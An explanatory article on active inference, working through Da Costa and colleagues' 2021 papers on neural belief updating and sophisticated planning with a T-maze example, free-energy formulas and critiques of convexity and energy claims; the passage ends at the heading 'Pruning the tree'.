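# Lancelot Da Costa's work on sophisticated inference and the neural plausibility of active inference

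## The two papers and the agent they describe

Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience that treats perception, planning and learning as probabilistic inference. An agent in this framework has a generative model, which is a probabilistic account of how the hidden states of its world change and how those states produce its observations. The agent infers which state the world is probably in from each new observation, and uses the model to predict where its possible actions would lead. A "belief" here is a probability distribution over hidden states and does not imply consciousness. Researchers have used the framework to simulate navigation, reading, visual search and psychiatric symptoms, and to control robots.

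Active inference refers to both a principle and a theory of mechanism, which Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) carefully distinguish in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*. They derive the principle from assumptions about systems that persist over time. The theory of mechanism, or "process theory", is a hypothesis about the computations a brain might use to put the principle into practice, and it could be false even if the principle holds.

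Two papers from early 2021 address the two main tasks of such an agent, forming beliefs and planning. The mathematician Lancelot Da Costa, then at Imperial College London and University College London (UCL), co-wrote both. He led the first, *Neural Dynamics under Active Inference*, which appeared in the journal *Entropy* on 12 April 2021. His co-authors were Thomas Parr, Biswa Sengupta and Karl Friston, the UCL neuroscientist most closely associated with active inference. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2021) asked whether populations of neurons could plausibly carry out the belief update, and whether the update would require little computation and energy.

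The other paper, *Sophisticated inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021), came out in *Neural Computation* in March 2021. Friston is the first author and Da Costa the second, followed by Danijar Hafner, Casper Hesp and Parr. The paper sets out a way of planning in which the agent takes into account how its own beliefs will change. The idea belongs to the group rather than to Da Costa alone, and *Sophisticated inference* traces the basic distinction to an appendix in a 2017 paper that Friston led. The two projects overlapped in time, since the preprint of the planning paper (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) already cites the neural paper under its earlier title, "Natural selection finds natural gradient".

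### A rat in a T-maze

Both papers assume that the agent models its world as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each time step, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state, often with some uncertainty. The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.

Both papers also simulate the same small problem. A rat starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. A reward lies in either the left or the right upper arm, and the rat does not know which. The bottom arm holds only a cue that indicates where the reward is. The rat can go straight to an upper arm and guess, or spend a move on reading the cue. Friston and colleagues first present the problem as a choice among three levers, with the extra rule that whoever commits to left or right cannot switch afterwards, so a wrong first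 guess forfeits the reward.

Da Costa and colleagues give the rat eight hidden states: four locations (centre, left arm, right arm, bottom arm), each paired with two possible places for the reward. The rat can make seven observations: one for the centre, two for the cue (left or right), and four for the upper arms, with or without the reward in each. Each of four actions moves the rat to one of the locations. In the planning paper, Friston and colleagues keep the eight states but split the observations into two channels, one for location and cue and one for the payoff, which can be nothing, a reward or a punishment such as a foot shock. Their trials have two moves and three observations, including one at the start.

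Four arrays of numbers specify the model.

A holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state. It is a table with a row for each of the seven observations above and a column for each of the eight states, and every column sums to one. The two columns for the centre are identical, because the centre looks the same wherever the reward is, so the rat learns nothing about the reward by staying there. The two columns for the bottom arm differ, because Friston and colleagues make the cue correct 95% of the time, so the observation "cue left" has probability 0.95 in one column and 0.05 in the other.

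B holds the probability of each next state given the present state, with a separate table for each action. In the T-maze, an action changes the rat's location with certainty and never moves the reward.

C holds the agent's preferences, written as costs. Friston and colleagues give the reward a cost of −2 and the punishment a cost of 2; the other observations in the example are neutral and can be set to 0. A cost in this framework is the negative logarithm of a probability, so C represents a distribution in which preferred observations are more likely. A negative log-probability cannot fall below zero, but adding the same constant to every cost changes no decision. Notation varies between publications, and the software paper *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, by Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues (2025), uses C for the probability distribution itself.

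D holds the agent's beliefs before the first observation. The rat knows that it starts at the centre and gives each side a probability of one half.

This way of specifying an agent is still in use. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) starts from the same kind of POMDP, with A again mapping hidden states to observations.

### Variational free energy: scoring a belief

Suppose the rat has moved to the bottom arm and the cue points left. How far should it shift its belief? Active inference answers with a score called variational free energy. Write $Q(s)$ for the agent's current belief about the hidden state $s$, and $P(o,s)$ for the probability that the generative model gives to state $s$ together with observation $o$. Then

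$$F = E_{Q}\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\big] = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\big]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{E_{Q}\big[\ln P(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

$E_Q$ denotes an average under the belief $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Complexity is thus how far the belief has moved from the prior $P(s)$, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. A good belief accounts for the observation without moving further from the prior than necessary.

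The units are nats, which measure information using natural logarithms. One bit, the information in a fair coin toss, is ln 2 nats, or about 0.69. A difference of three nats corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, and the difference of four between the rat's reward and its punishment corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1.

The trade-off shows up in the rat's case. If it ignored the cue and stayed at 50–50, complexity would be zero but accuracy poor, and F would come to 1.52 nats. At 95% for the left arm, F is 0.69. If the rat jumped to complete certainty, accuracy would improve a little further, but complexity would rise by more, and F would go back up to 0.74. The minimum lies at 95%, which is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. This is no coincidence, since F can also take the form

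$$F = D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big] - \ln P(o)$$

The last term does not depend on the belief $Q$, so lowering F brings $Q$ closer to the exact Bayesian posterior $P(s\mid o)$. The agent could apply Bayes' rule directly in a maze with eight states, but in large models the required sum over all possible histories becomes intractable. Minimising F over a simpler family of beliefs gives an approximation that the agent can compute.

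In the preprint of the neural paper, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) write out the version for a whole trial of $T$ steps, of which the agent has so far observed $t$, under a given sequence of actions:

$$F = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \mathbf{s}_\tau\cdot\ln \mathbf{s}_\tau \;-\; \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} o_\tau\cdot(\ln A)\,\mathbf{s}_\tau \;-\; \mathbf{s}_1\cdot\ln D \;-\; \sum_{\tau=2}^{T} \mathbf{s}_\tau\cdot(\ln B_{\tau-1})\,\mathbf{s}_{\tau-1}$$

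Here $\mathbf{s}_\tau$ is the vector of probabilities that the agent gives to the states at step $\tau$, and $B_{\tau-1}$ is the table for the preceding action. The first term favours spread-out beliefs. The other terms favour beliefs that fit the observations (through A), the starting point (through D) and how the world changes (through B). C does not appear, so under a given sequence of actions, the rat's preferences have no influence on what it infers.

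### Expected free energy: scoring an action

Preferences enter when the agent chooses what to do. It cannot compute F for an observation that it has not made yet, but it can predict which observations an action $u$ would bring and average over them. The resulting score is the expected free energy. With preferences over observations, and with $P_C(o)$ for the distribution that C encodes, it reads

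$$G(u) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(o\mid u)\,\|\,P_C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{Q(s\mid u)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Lower expected free energy, the sum of risk and ambiguity, is better. Risk is the gap between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy $H$, or uncertainty, of the observation given the state. It is high where the senses are unreliable, such as in a dark room, and turning on a light lowers it.

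The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to read:

$$G(u) = \underbrace{E_{Q(o\mid u)}\big[C(o)\big]}_{\text{expected cost}} - \underbrace{E_{Q(o\mid u)}\Big[D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid o,u)\,\|\,Q(s\mid u)\big]\Big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

Information gain is how far, in nats, the agent expects an observation to move its beliefs. An action can therefore score well because it leads to something the agent wants or because it will teach the agent something. Active inference handles the choice between exploring and exploiting by scoring both in the same unit.

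The forms match because risk equals the expected cost minus the entropy of the predicted observations, while ambiguity is the entropy that remains once the state is known. Their sum is the expected cost minus the difference between the two entropies, and that difference is the information gain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that risk and ambiguity each contain one of the two entropies.

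The rat's first move lets us check the two forms against each other. Staying at the centre and visiting the cue both lead to neutral observations, so each has an expected cost of zero. Staying gives the rat no information, while visiting a cue that is right 95% of the time yields an expected 0.49 nats, compared with 0.69 for a perfect cue. So the second form scores staying at 0 and visiting at −0.49. In the first form, visiting adds 0.20 nats of ambiguity because the cue is sometimes wrong, and lowers risk by 0.69 because the rat's prediction spreads over two acceptable observations instead of one. The difference between the two moves is again −0.49.

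The agreement is exact when preferences concern observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) adds that the proof requires the same likelihood, A, to link states to observations in both the agent's forecast and the distribution it aims for. When preferences concern hidden states, as in the main form Friston and colleagues use, risk compares predicted states with preferred states, and G has an extra term. This term is the average divergence between the beliefs the agent would hold after observing and the beliefs its preferences imply. Because the term is never negative, risk over states plus ambiguity is an upper bound on expected cost minus information gain. In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues replace one kind of risk with the other by assuming that the term is close to zero.

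That assumption can fail even in the T-maze. Suppose the rat has become 90% sure that the reward is on the left, while its preferences over states give both reward locations equal weight. The extra term is then a penalty of 0.37 nats for staying at the centre and 0.08 nats for visiting the cue, so the choice between the forms affects how the rat compares the two moves.

An agent that is unsure of its model can gain information about the model as well as the present state, for example by learning how reliable the cue is. The literature calls this part of information gain "novelty", and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) lists it as a third component of expected free energy, beside risk and ambiguity.

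### From scores to choices

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. For a list of real numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it returns

$$\sigma(x)_k = \frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

Softmax outputs are positive, sum to one and depend only on the differences between the inputs. Lower expected free energy is better, so the agent applies softmax to $-G$. If the rat could choose only between staying and visiting the cue, the scores above would give the visit a probability of 62%. An earlier version of the theory, in *Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017), first multiplies the scores by a precision parameter. As precision increases, the agent goes from choosing almost at random to almost always taking the best-scoring option.

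The 2017 paper also represents what can be called the standard scheme, in which the agent scores fixed sequences of actions, known as policies. A policy might be "go to the cue, then go left". The sequence is the same whatever the cue shows.

### The agent's cycle

Da Costa and colleagues break the agent's activity into five steps, which repeat:

1. Observe. The rat arrives somewhere and receives an observation, such as "cue left".
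2. Update beliefs. It adjusts its probabilities over hidden states to lower variational free energy.
3. Score actions. It computes the expected free energy of each action or sequence that it is considering.
4. Act. It carries out the best-scoring action.
5. Learn. It revises the model itself. The agent keeps a running count of how often each observation has gone with each state, weighted by how strongly it believed in that state, and recomputes A from the counts. It can learn D in the same way: if the reward keeps turning up on the left, the rat begins later trials expecting it there.

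In simulations, the fifth step usually happens at the end of a trial, because learning needs evidence from many observations, while the agent has to update its beliefs about the current state after each one.

*Neural Dynamics under Active Inference* is about the second step, and *Sophisticated inference* is mainly about the third, where it replaces the scoring of fixed sequences with a recursive calculation. The papers do not describe two parts of one program, because the agent in *Sophisticated inference* updates its beliefs with exact Bayesian calculations rather than the approximate, neuron-like scheme studied in the other paper.

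## Updating beliefs about the present, and whether neurons could do it

Once the rat has read the cue, Bayes' rule takes it from 50% to 95% in a single calculation. Neurons need time to change their activity, so a theory of how a brain might perform the update has to describe the route as well as the destination. *Neural Dynamics under Active Inference* studies a rule that consists of two equations:

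$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\nabla_{s}F, \qquad s = \sigma(v)$$

The vector $s$ holds the agent's probabilities for the hidden states, and $v$ holds one unrestricted real number per state. The gradient $\nabla_s F$ gives how fast variational free energy changes as each probability increases. The entries of $v$ accumulate the negative of this gradient, and the softmax function $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities.

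### The neural reading

Da Costa and colleagues assign a population of neurons to each hidden state. They interpret $v$ as the population's average membrane potential, $s$ as its firing rate and the gradient as a prediction error. The last of these is easiest to see for a single observation, where

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_i} = \ln s_i - \ln P(o,s_i) + 1$$

This is the gap between the agent's log-belief in state $i$ and the value the generative model supports, plus a constant that is the same for every state and so doesn't affect the softmax output. When the belief reaches the Bayesian answer, the gaps are all equal, and the populations' potentials stop moving relative to one another.

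Over a whole trial, the error for time step $\tau$ has more parts. Leaving out the constant, it is

$$\ln \mathbf{s}_\tau - (\ln A)^{\top} o_\tau - (\ln B_{\tau-1})\,\mathbf{s}_{\tau-1} - (\ln B_\tau)^{\top}\mathbf{s}_{\tau+1}$$

The agent corrects each belief using the observation at that step and its beliefs about the steps before and after. After reading the cue, the rat also revises its belief about where the reward was at the start. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Neural representation in active inference* that a brain might store the generative model in synaptic connections, which change slowly, and the beliefs in the activity of neurons.

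The link between potential and firing rate comes from older models of neural populations, in which a neuron fires when its potential crosses a threshold. Wilson and Cowan showed in 1973 that if the distribution of thresholds has a single peak, the population's firing rate follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, as its average potential rises. Marreiros and colleagues later attributed the curve, more plausibly, to variation in potentials within the population, which is much larger than the variation in thresholds. The curve is steeper when the potentials vary less.

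Softmax extends the sigmoid to several populations. With two, the first one's share of the firing is the sigmoid of $v_1 - v_2$. This extension assumes that every population's rate depends on the potentials of all the others, which requires some form of competition. Two independent populations with a potential of 2 on a standard sigmoid would each fire at 88% of their maximum, whereas softmax gives them 50% each. In the published peer-review record for Da Costa and colleagues' paper, a referee asked for a clearer account of this extension and wondered whether the populations were competing. Da Costa and colleagues changed "coupled" in the preprint to "competing" in the journal version, but did not specify which circuit would do the normalising.

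There is good evidence that some neurons signal discrete states. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, and Hubel and Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. As further support, Da Costa and colleagues note that simulations with this rule can imitate a range of familiar electrical responses, such as the weaker response to a repeated stimulus. They describe this support as post hoc and call for tests against recordings.

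### One step of the update

Suppose there are two hidden states with a flat prior, and the agent makes an observation that has probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.1 in the second. The agent's beliefs start at (0.5, 0.5). Without the constant, its prediction errors are ln 0.5 − ln 0.45 = 0.105 for the first state and ln 0.5 − ln 0.05 = 2.303 for the second.

A computer has to replace continuous change by small steps of size $\epsilon$:

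$$s \leftarrow \sigma(\ln s - \epsilon\,\nabla_s F)$$

With the paper's step size of 0.25, the two potentials go from −0.693 each to −0.719 and −1.269. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.634 and 0.366. Further steps take the first probability to 0.723, then 0.781, and eventually to 0.9, the Bayesian answer. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap in log-odds. A step size of 1 would reach 0.9 in one step, so in a problem this simple, the neural interpretation is the only reason to use smaller steps.

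### Steepest descent in information space

Da Costa and colleagues asked whether this route is efficient, which requires a measure of distance between beliefs. The Fisher information metric measures a small step by how much it changes the distribution, and gives it the squared length $\sum_i (ds_i)^2/s_i$. Subtraction would treat a move from 98% to 99% the same as a move from 50% to 51%, although the first halves the remaining doubt and the second hardly matters. Under the Fisher metric, the first move is about four times as long as the second.

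The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures distance. Ordinary gradient descent uses plain Euclidean distance. Natural gradient descent, which the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari developed, uses the Fisher metric instead. For probabilities that must sum to one, it follows

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_i} - \sum_j s_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}\Big)$$

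The sum subtracts the average gradient, which keeps the total probability at one. In the example, the average error is 1.204, so a natural-gradient step of size 0.25 raises the first probability from 0.5 to 0.637, compared with 0.634 under the softmax rule.

Da Costa and colleagues use a Taylor approximation to explain the similarity. A softmax step multiplies each $s_i$ by $e^{-\epsilon\,\partial F/\partial s_i}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. When $\epsilon$ is small, the exponential is close to $1 - \epsilon\,\partial F/\partial s_i$, which gives a natural-gradient step followed by the same rescaling. They caution that smaller steps also mean more steps, so the differences might not add up to zero in continuous time, and they use simulations to check that the approximation holds.

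The caution is unnecessary, because the two routes coincide exactly in continuous time. The derivative of softmax is $\partial s_i/\partial v_j = s_i(\delta_{ij} - s_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial v_j}\frac{dv_j}{dt} = -\sum_j s_i(\delta_{ij}-s_j)\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives the natural-gradient equation above for any function $F$. The accumulated difference shrinks with $\epsilon$, because the difference per step shrinks with $\epsilon^2$ while the number of steps grows with $1/\epsilon$.

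This is a known result in optimisation, where the softmax rule is an example of mirror descent. Mirror descent takes its gradient steps in a second set of coordinates, here $v$, and maps the result back. *Sampling with Mirrored Stein Operators* (2021) gives the continuous version in the same form as the neural rule and notes that it is equivalent to a natural-gradient flow. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), on reinforcement learning, notes that the matrix of softmax derivatives also produces the natural gradient on probabilities. *The Information Geometry of Mirror Descent* (2013) proves that, even for finite steps, mirror descent is natural gradient descent in the second set of coordinates, so the neural rule is more than an approximation to the natural gradient.

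### What the simulations compared

Da Costa and colleagues compared agents that used the softmax rule with agents that differed only in updating their beliefs by discrete natural-gradient steps. They ran 128 agents of each kind for 24 trials on two tasks. In the T-maze, the reward was in a random arm for the first three trials and in a fixed arm afterwards. In the other task, agents had to discover a hidden rule and use it to predict the next item in a sequence. The model for this task has 144 hidden states and 48 possible observations.

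The score was information length, the distance that beliefs travel during updating, so shorter is better. In their preprint, Da Costa and colleagues derive the length $2\lVert\sqrt{s'}-\sqrt{s}\rVert$ for a step from $s$ to $s'$. In the example above, the first step has length 0.27, and the whole route from 0.5 to 0.9 has length 0.93. The formula measures along a straight line through a curved space, so it understates the true distance, but by less than 0.1% for steps this small.

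| Task | Softmax rule: mean (median) | Natural gradient: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze | 2.7075 (2.9776) | 2.7793 (3.1163) |
| Rule learning | 14.3573 (16.2099) | 13.8588 (16.1058) |

The journal prints the first mean as "7075". The reported mean difference of −0.0718 shows that it should be 2.7075.

The softmax rule took slightly shorter paths in the T-maze and slightly longer ones in rule learning, with both differences under 4%. Since the two schemes coincide in continuous time, the differences must come from the finite step size or from chance variation between runs. The paper's method of normalizing the probabilities may contribute. It divides by their sum, whereas the equation above subtracts the average gradient. At a step size of 0.25, the paper's method would give 0.696 in the two-state example instead of 0.637.

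Information length also rose abruptly in the T-maze at the ninth trial, when the agents had learned that the reward stayed in the same place. Every belief update started from the middle of the space of beliefs, so the beliefs of an agent that already knew the answer moved to the same corner several times per trial. Da Costa and colleagues suggest starting each update from the result of the previous one, which would shorten the paths and be more biologically realistic.

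The comparison shows that two closely related algorithms behave alike at a practical step size. It is weaker evidence that either is efficient, because neither was compared with an unrelated method. One referee of Da Costa and colleagues' paper similarly found the simulation support limited and asked for a test on a more complex free-energy landscape.

### Is the free energy convex?

The paper's case for short paths also relies on convexity. A convex function has no separate valleys, so a path that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in the wrong one. In an appendix to the preprint, Da Costa and colleagues argue that the free energy of a whole trial is convex because each of its terms is. This argument fails for the last term, which multiplies beliefs about one time step by beliefs about the next. They treat that term as convex because it is a positive combination of second-degree polynomials,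 but the product of two different variables, $xy$, is a second-degree polynomial that is not convex.

A small example shows that this matters. Take two states, two time steps, no observations, a flat prior and a 95% chance of staying in the same state. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the agent gives to the first state at each step. At $x = y = 0.5$, the matrix of second derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2\ln 19 \\ -2\ln 19 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

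The Hessian's eigenvalues are 4 + 2 ln 19 = 9.89 and 4 − 2 ln 19 = −1.89, and the negative one shows that free energy is not convex. Free energy falls from 0.83 nats at this point to about 0.62 at either of two minima, where both probabilities are near 0.92 or both are near 0.08. The correct answer is 50% at each step because the agent has seen nothing, but a slight nudge in either direction would make it confident without evidence.

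This problem arises because this free energy treats beliefs about different time steps as independent, so the agent cannot represent "the same state both times, but I don't know which". In this example, the midpoint stops being a minimum once the chance that the state stays the same exceeds about 88%. Such persistence is common, and in the T-maze the reward never moves during a trial.

The main text of the journal version still describes the free energy as convex, but it is convex only in the belief about one time step while the others stay fixed. Even without full convexity, the continuous rule never increases free energy, so beliefs never get worse by the agent's own measure, though they may settle in a local minimum that is not the global one.

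The simulated agents used a different formula, the marginal approximation. In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues explain that it keeps the simplicity of treating time steps separately but comes closer to the results of a more accurate method. The counterexample therefore does not show that the simulated rats went wrong, and the appendix would not have guaranteed their success even with a sound proof.

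Convexity would not have guaranteed short paths either, since the steepest way down a single smooth valley can still curve. Da Costa and colleagues show one belief trajectory much longer than the shortest route, but report that such cases were a small minority.

### Does a short path save energy?

Da Costa and colleagues conclude that the neural rule uses both metabolic energy and computation efficiently. Their argument starts from Rolf Landauer's observation that changing information generates heat. They then claim that the information length of a path corresponds directly to the energy used in travelling along it, citing work in physics by Crooks and Ito.

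They measured no energy use, and the simulations contain no ion pumps or synapses whose consumption could be counted. Path length also corresponds to energy use more loosely than the wording suggests. In slow changes close to equilibrium, a system can give off heat at a rate proportional to the square of its speed through information space. The minimum total heat for a path of length $L$ completed in time $T$ is then proportional to $L^2/T$, so covering the same path twice as fast doubles the minimum.

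The physics also doesn't apply directly to the brain, because thermodynamic length concerns probabilities of a system's own physical states, whereas the length in the simulations concerns probabilities that neurons represent about the outside world. In the model, if every population's membrane potential rose by the same amount, softmax would return the same beliefs and the information length would be zero, even though real neurons would have spent energy moving ions. Short belief paths might go along with low energy use, but someone would have to show this for a specific neural circuit.

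### The choice of metric

Da Costa and colleagues call the Fisher metric the canonical choice for measuring distances between beliefs. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, had already questioned whether such a choice carries over to biology. They compare the problem to a mountaineer who plans the steepest route on a distorted map by drawing a line at right angles to its contours. On the real mountain, that line is not the steepest route. Likewise, a cost function alone does not determine how a brain will reduce the cost, because each metric gives a different route to the same minimum.

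In the two-state example, one step of the neural rule moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.634. One step of ordinary gradient descent would move it to 0.775 if applied to the probabilities, or to 0.568 if applied to the potentials. All three rules end at 0.9.

Up to a scaling factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same when one summarises data without losing relevant information. But Surace and colleagues see no clear reason why natural selection would favour it, and suggest that a metric might instead reflect how much metabolic energy each change requires. They discuss one set of measurements of how synapses adjust the amount and reliability of their signalling. After suitable scaling, those data were consistent with Euclidean distance, though probably too sparse to exclude a metric based on metabolic energy.

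By the chain-rule result, the neural rule implies the Fisher metric, so this objection now applies to the rule rather than the metric. The assumptions that need defending are that potentials accumulate the gradient with respect to firing rates, and that softmax links the two. Observing a trajectory may not settle whether neurons follow a natural gradient, because *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) describes a learning process that is a natural-gradient flow for one cost function and an ordinary gradient flow for another.

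### What recordings have shown

Da Costa and colleagues describe what a proper test would involve. Researchers would first identify the generative model an animal uses by fitting candidate models to its choices. They would then compare the neural responses that different versions of free energy predict, and test the best version against rival theories using real recordings.

Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) took a step in this direction in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*. Friston is also an author, so the work is not independent of the original group. They simulated three earlier experiments in which monkeys prepared a sequence of movements, and made no new recordings. Their model infers all the steps of a plan at once, with a separate set of model neurons for each step.

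In the first experiment, monkeys moved a cursor through a maze, and neurons in the prefrontal cortex signalled several future movements at once. The model used 60 neurons to represent five possible movements at three steps. Once it had inferred a plan such as up, left, left, the neurons for all three movements stayed active together. Activity for the first movement rose fastest, although nobody had programmed that order in.

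The other two experiments involved remembering a series of targets and looking at them in order, or sometimes in reverse. The model reproduced the nearly independent patterns of activity recorded for the first, second and third positions. It also matched a difference in timing. When monkeys knew they would have to reverse a sequence of unknown length, they could not yet assign the first target to a position, and the corresponding activity did not build up early.

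Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Donnarumma and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some features to fit the data, such as each model neuron's weak response to neighbouring targets. The separate patterns for each position result largely from giving each step its own neurons, though they argue that inferring a whole plan requires this. The build-up of activity over time is more informative because it comes from the inference itself. But other models can also activate the first element of a sequence first, and recurrent neural networks trained on spatial planning also learn to hold all the steps at once.

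None of the three comparisons tests the features that set the 2021 rule apart, such as the softmax link between potential and firing rate or the exact path that beliefs take. The 2026 model does make two testable predictions, which Donnarumma and colleagues leave for future experiments. Disrupting the brief activity that signals each target as it appears should impair the animal's inference about the whole sequence. After two targets, activity for the remaining candidates should rise before the third target appears, because no target occurs twice.

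## Planning over future beliefs

The update rules determine what the rat believes after it reads the cue, but the rat must first decide whether to read it. In the standard scheme, the rat chooses among fixed sequences of actions. None of these can express the sensible plan, which is to visit the cue and then go to whichever arm it indicates. "Cue, then left" and "cue, then right" each lead to the wrong arm half the time.

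In control theory, open-loop planning uses a fixed sequence of actions, while closed-loop planning lets later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way. An agent that replans after every real observation can still be open-loop if it scores only fixed action sequences when choosing its next move. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, argue that closed-loop planning is the essential feature of sophisticated inference, and that its tree search is only one way to achieve it.

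### Beliefs about beliefs

Friston and colleagues take "sophistication" from economics, where it means having beliefs about beliefs, either one's own or someone else's. In game theory, a player has a sophistication of one if she has beliefs about her opponent, and of two if she has beliefs about what the opponent believes about her strategy. In single-agent planning, a sophisticated agent has beliefs about its own future beliefs. The standard agent considers "what would happen if I did that", while the sophisticated agent considers "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that".

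The rat can predict that visiting the cue will make it confident of one side or the other, and that it will then be able to choose well. It does not know which side it will be, so its future belief, averaged over the two possible readings, is still 50–50.

### The recursion

Suppose the agent holds a belief $b$ over hidden states and is considering an action $u$. It proceeds as follows:

1. Predict states. The transition table B turns the current belief into a predicted one, $b^u(s') = \sum_s P(s'\mid s,u)\,b(s)$.
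2. Predict observations. The table A gives each observation a probability, $Q(o\mid b,u) = \sum_{s'} P(o\mid s')\,b^u(s')$.
3. Update the belief for each possible observation. Bayes' rule gives $b_o(s') = P(o\mid s')\,b^u(s')\,/\,Q(o\mid b,u)$.
4. Score every next action from each updated belief, by repeating the same steps until the planning horizon.
5. Average the scores back up the tree, first over next actions and then over observations.
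6. Apply softmax to $-G$ to obtain probabilities for the first action.

In one line, with $g$ for the expected free energy of a single move,

$$G(b,u) = g(b,u) + \sum_o Q(o\mid b,u)\sum_{u'} Q(u'\mid b_o)\,G(b_o,u')$$

The probabilities $Q(u'\mid b_o)$ also come from a softmax of $-G$, so the agent predicts its later choices using the same rule it will use to make them. At the horizon, only $g$ remains. Champion, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) show in *Branching Time Active Inference* that passing scores backward in the fifth step, from the ends of the branches to the root, corresponds to sophisticated inference, while passing them forward corresponds to the standard scheme.

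The preprint of the planning paper gives the softmax as $\sigma[G]$, without the minus sign. This must be a slip, because it would make the worst action the most likely, and elsewhere in the preprint, plans with lower expected free energy are more probable.

Readers who know reinforcement learning will recognise the shape of the recursion. The Bellman equation gives each state $s$ the value

$$V(s) = \max_u\Big[r(s,u) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,u)\,V(s')\Big]$$

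where $r$ is the immediate reward. It works on states, so it suits an agent that can see which state it is in. The rat cannot. "Reward on the left" and "reward on the right" are different states that call for different actions, and a visit to the cue changes neither of them. Only the rat's belief changes, so only a recursion over beliefs can give the visit its full value.

In 2021, Friston and colleagues cited work on planning over beliefs going back to 1965. They said that their scheme recovers an existing method, Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, when the softmax becomes so sharp that it always picks the best action. The main difference is that Bayes-adaptive agents maximise whatever reward function the designer supplies, whereas expected free energy also rewards information that the task does not require.

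The third step uses exact Bayesian filtering rather than the gradient flow proposed for neurons, so the planner avoids the false certainty that comes from treating time steps as independent. *On efficient computation in active inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023), which Da Costa co-wrote, calls a similar update somewhat biologically plausible because neurons could carry it out by passing messages locally. But this applies only to the belief update, and *Sophisticated inference* gives no neural account of the tree search, which would require a brain to keep many hypothetical beliefs separate from its actual one and combine their scores in the right order.

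### A worked example

The following T-maze variant is an illustration that does not come from the paper. The cue always identifies the favoured arm, which gives a win with probability 0.95, while the other arm gives one with probability 0.05. A win scores −2 and a loss scores +4, with lower scores being better. A rat that enters an arm must stay there. The example simplifies the arithmetic by having the rat assume that it will take the best next action instead of averaging over several.

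With a planning horizon of one move, staying at the centre scores 0. The cue has no cost and resolves a 50–50 question, so it scores −ln 2, or −0.69. Entering an arm has an expected cost of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 4 = 1, but the result would also give the rat 0.49 nats of information about which arm is favoured, which reduces the score to +0.51.

With two moves, the rat adds the score of what it would do next:

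- After staying, its best next move is the cue, for a total of −0.69.
- After the cue, it knows the favoured arm, where its expected cost is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 4 = −1.7. The total is −2.39.
- After entering an arm, it has to remain there. The expected cost is again 1, and a second result adds only 0.12 nats of information, because the first has already told it most of what there is to learn. The total is +1.39.

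Under softmax, the rat would choose the cue 48% of the time with one move and 81% with two. Under the printed $\sigma[G]$, the rat with two moves would instead enter one of the upper arms 93% of the time.

The table compares the recursive planner with a standard one when visiting the cue carries a penalty of 1. The standard planner also looks two moves ahead, but it scores fixed sequences of moves and rates each first move by the best sequence that starts with it.

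| First move | One move ahead | Two moves, recursive | Two moves, fixed sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Free cue* | | | |
| Stay | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Cue | −0.69 | −2.39 | −1.39 |
| Arm | +0.51 | +1.39 | +1.01 |
| *Cue costs 1* | | | |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue | +0.31 | −1.39 | +0.31 |
| Arm | +0.51 | +1.39 | +1.01 |

When visiting the cue carries a penalty, both the one-move rat and the rat that compares fixed sequences stay at the centre. The sequence-comparing rat looks as far ahead as the recursive rat, but its belief is still 50–50 when it scores the second move, so an arm looks as risky after the cue as before it. Only the recursive rat recognises that the cue makes the next choice safe.

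The standard planner has another flaw, which appears with the free cue. Its best sequence is to visit the cue twice, because it never updates its belief within the plan and so counts the same 0.69 nats of information both times.

The recursive rat would go to the cue even if information had no value in itself. On costs alone, going to the cue scores −1.7 and staying scores 0. Friston and colleagues describe their version of the game as confounding agents that consider only expected payoff, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. Fixed sequences do all have the same expected payoff, but a plan that follows the cue has a higher one.

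### Pruning the tree

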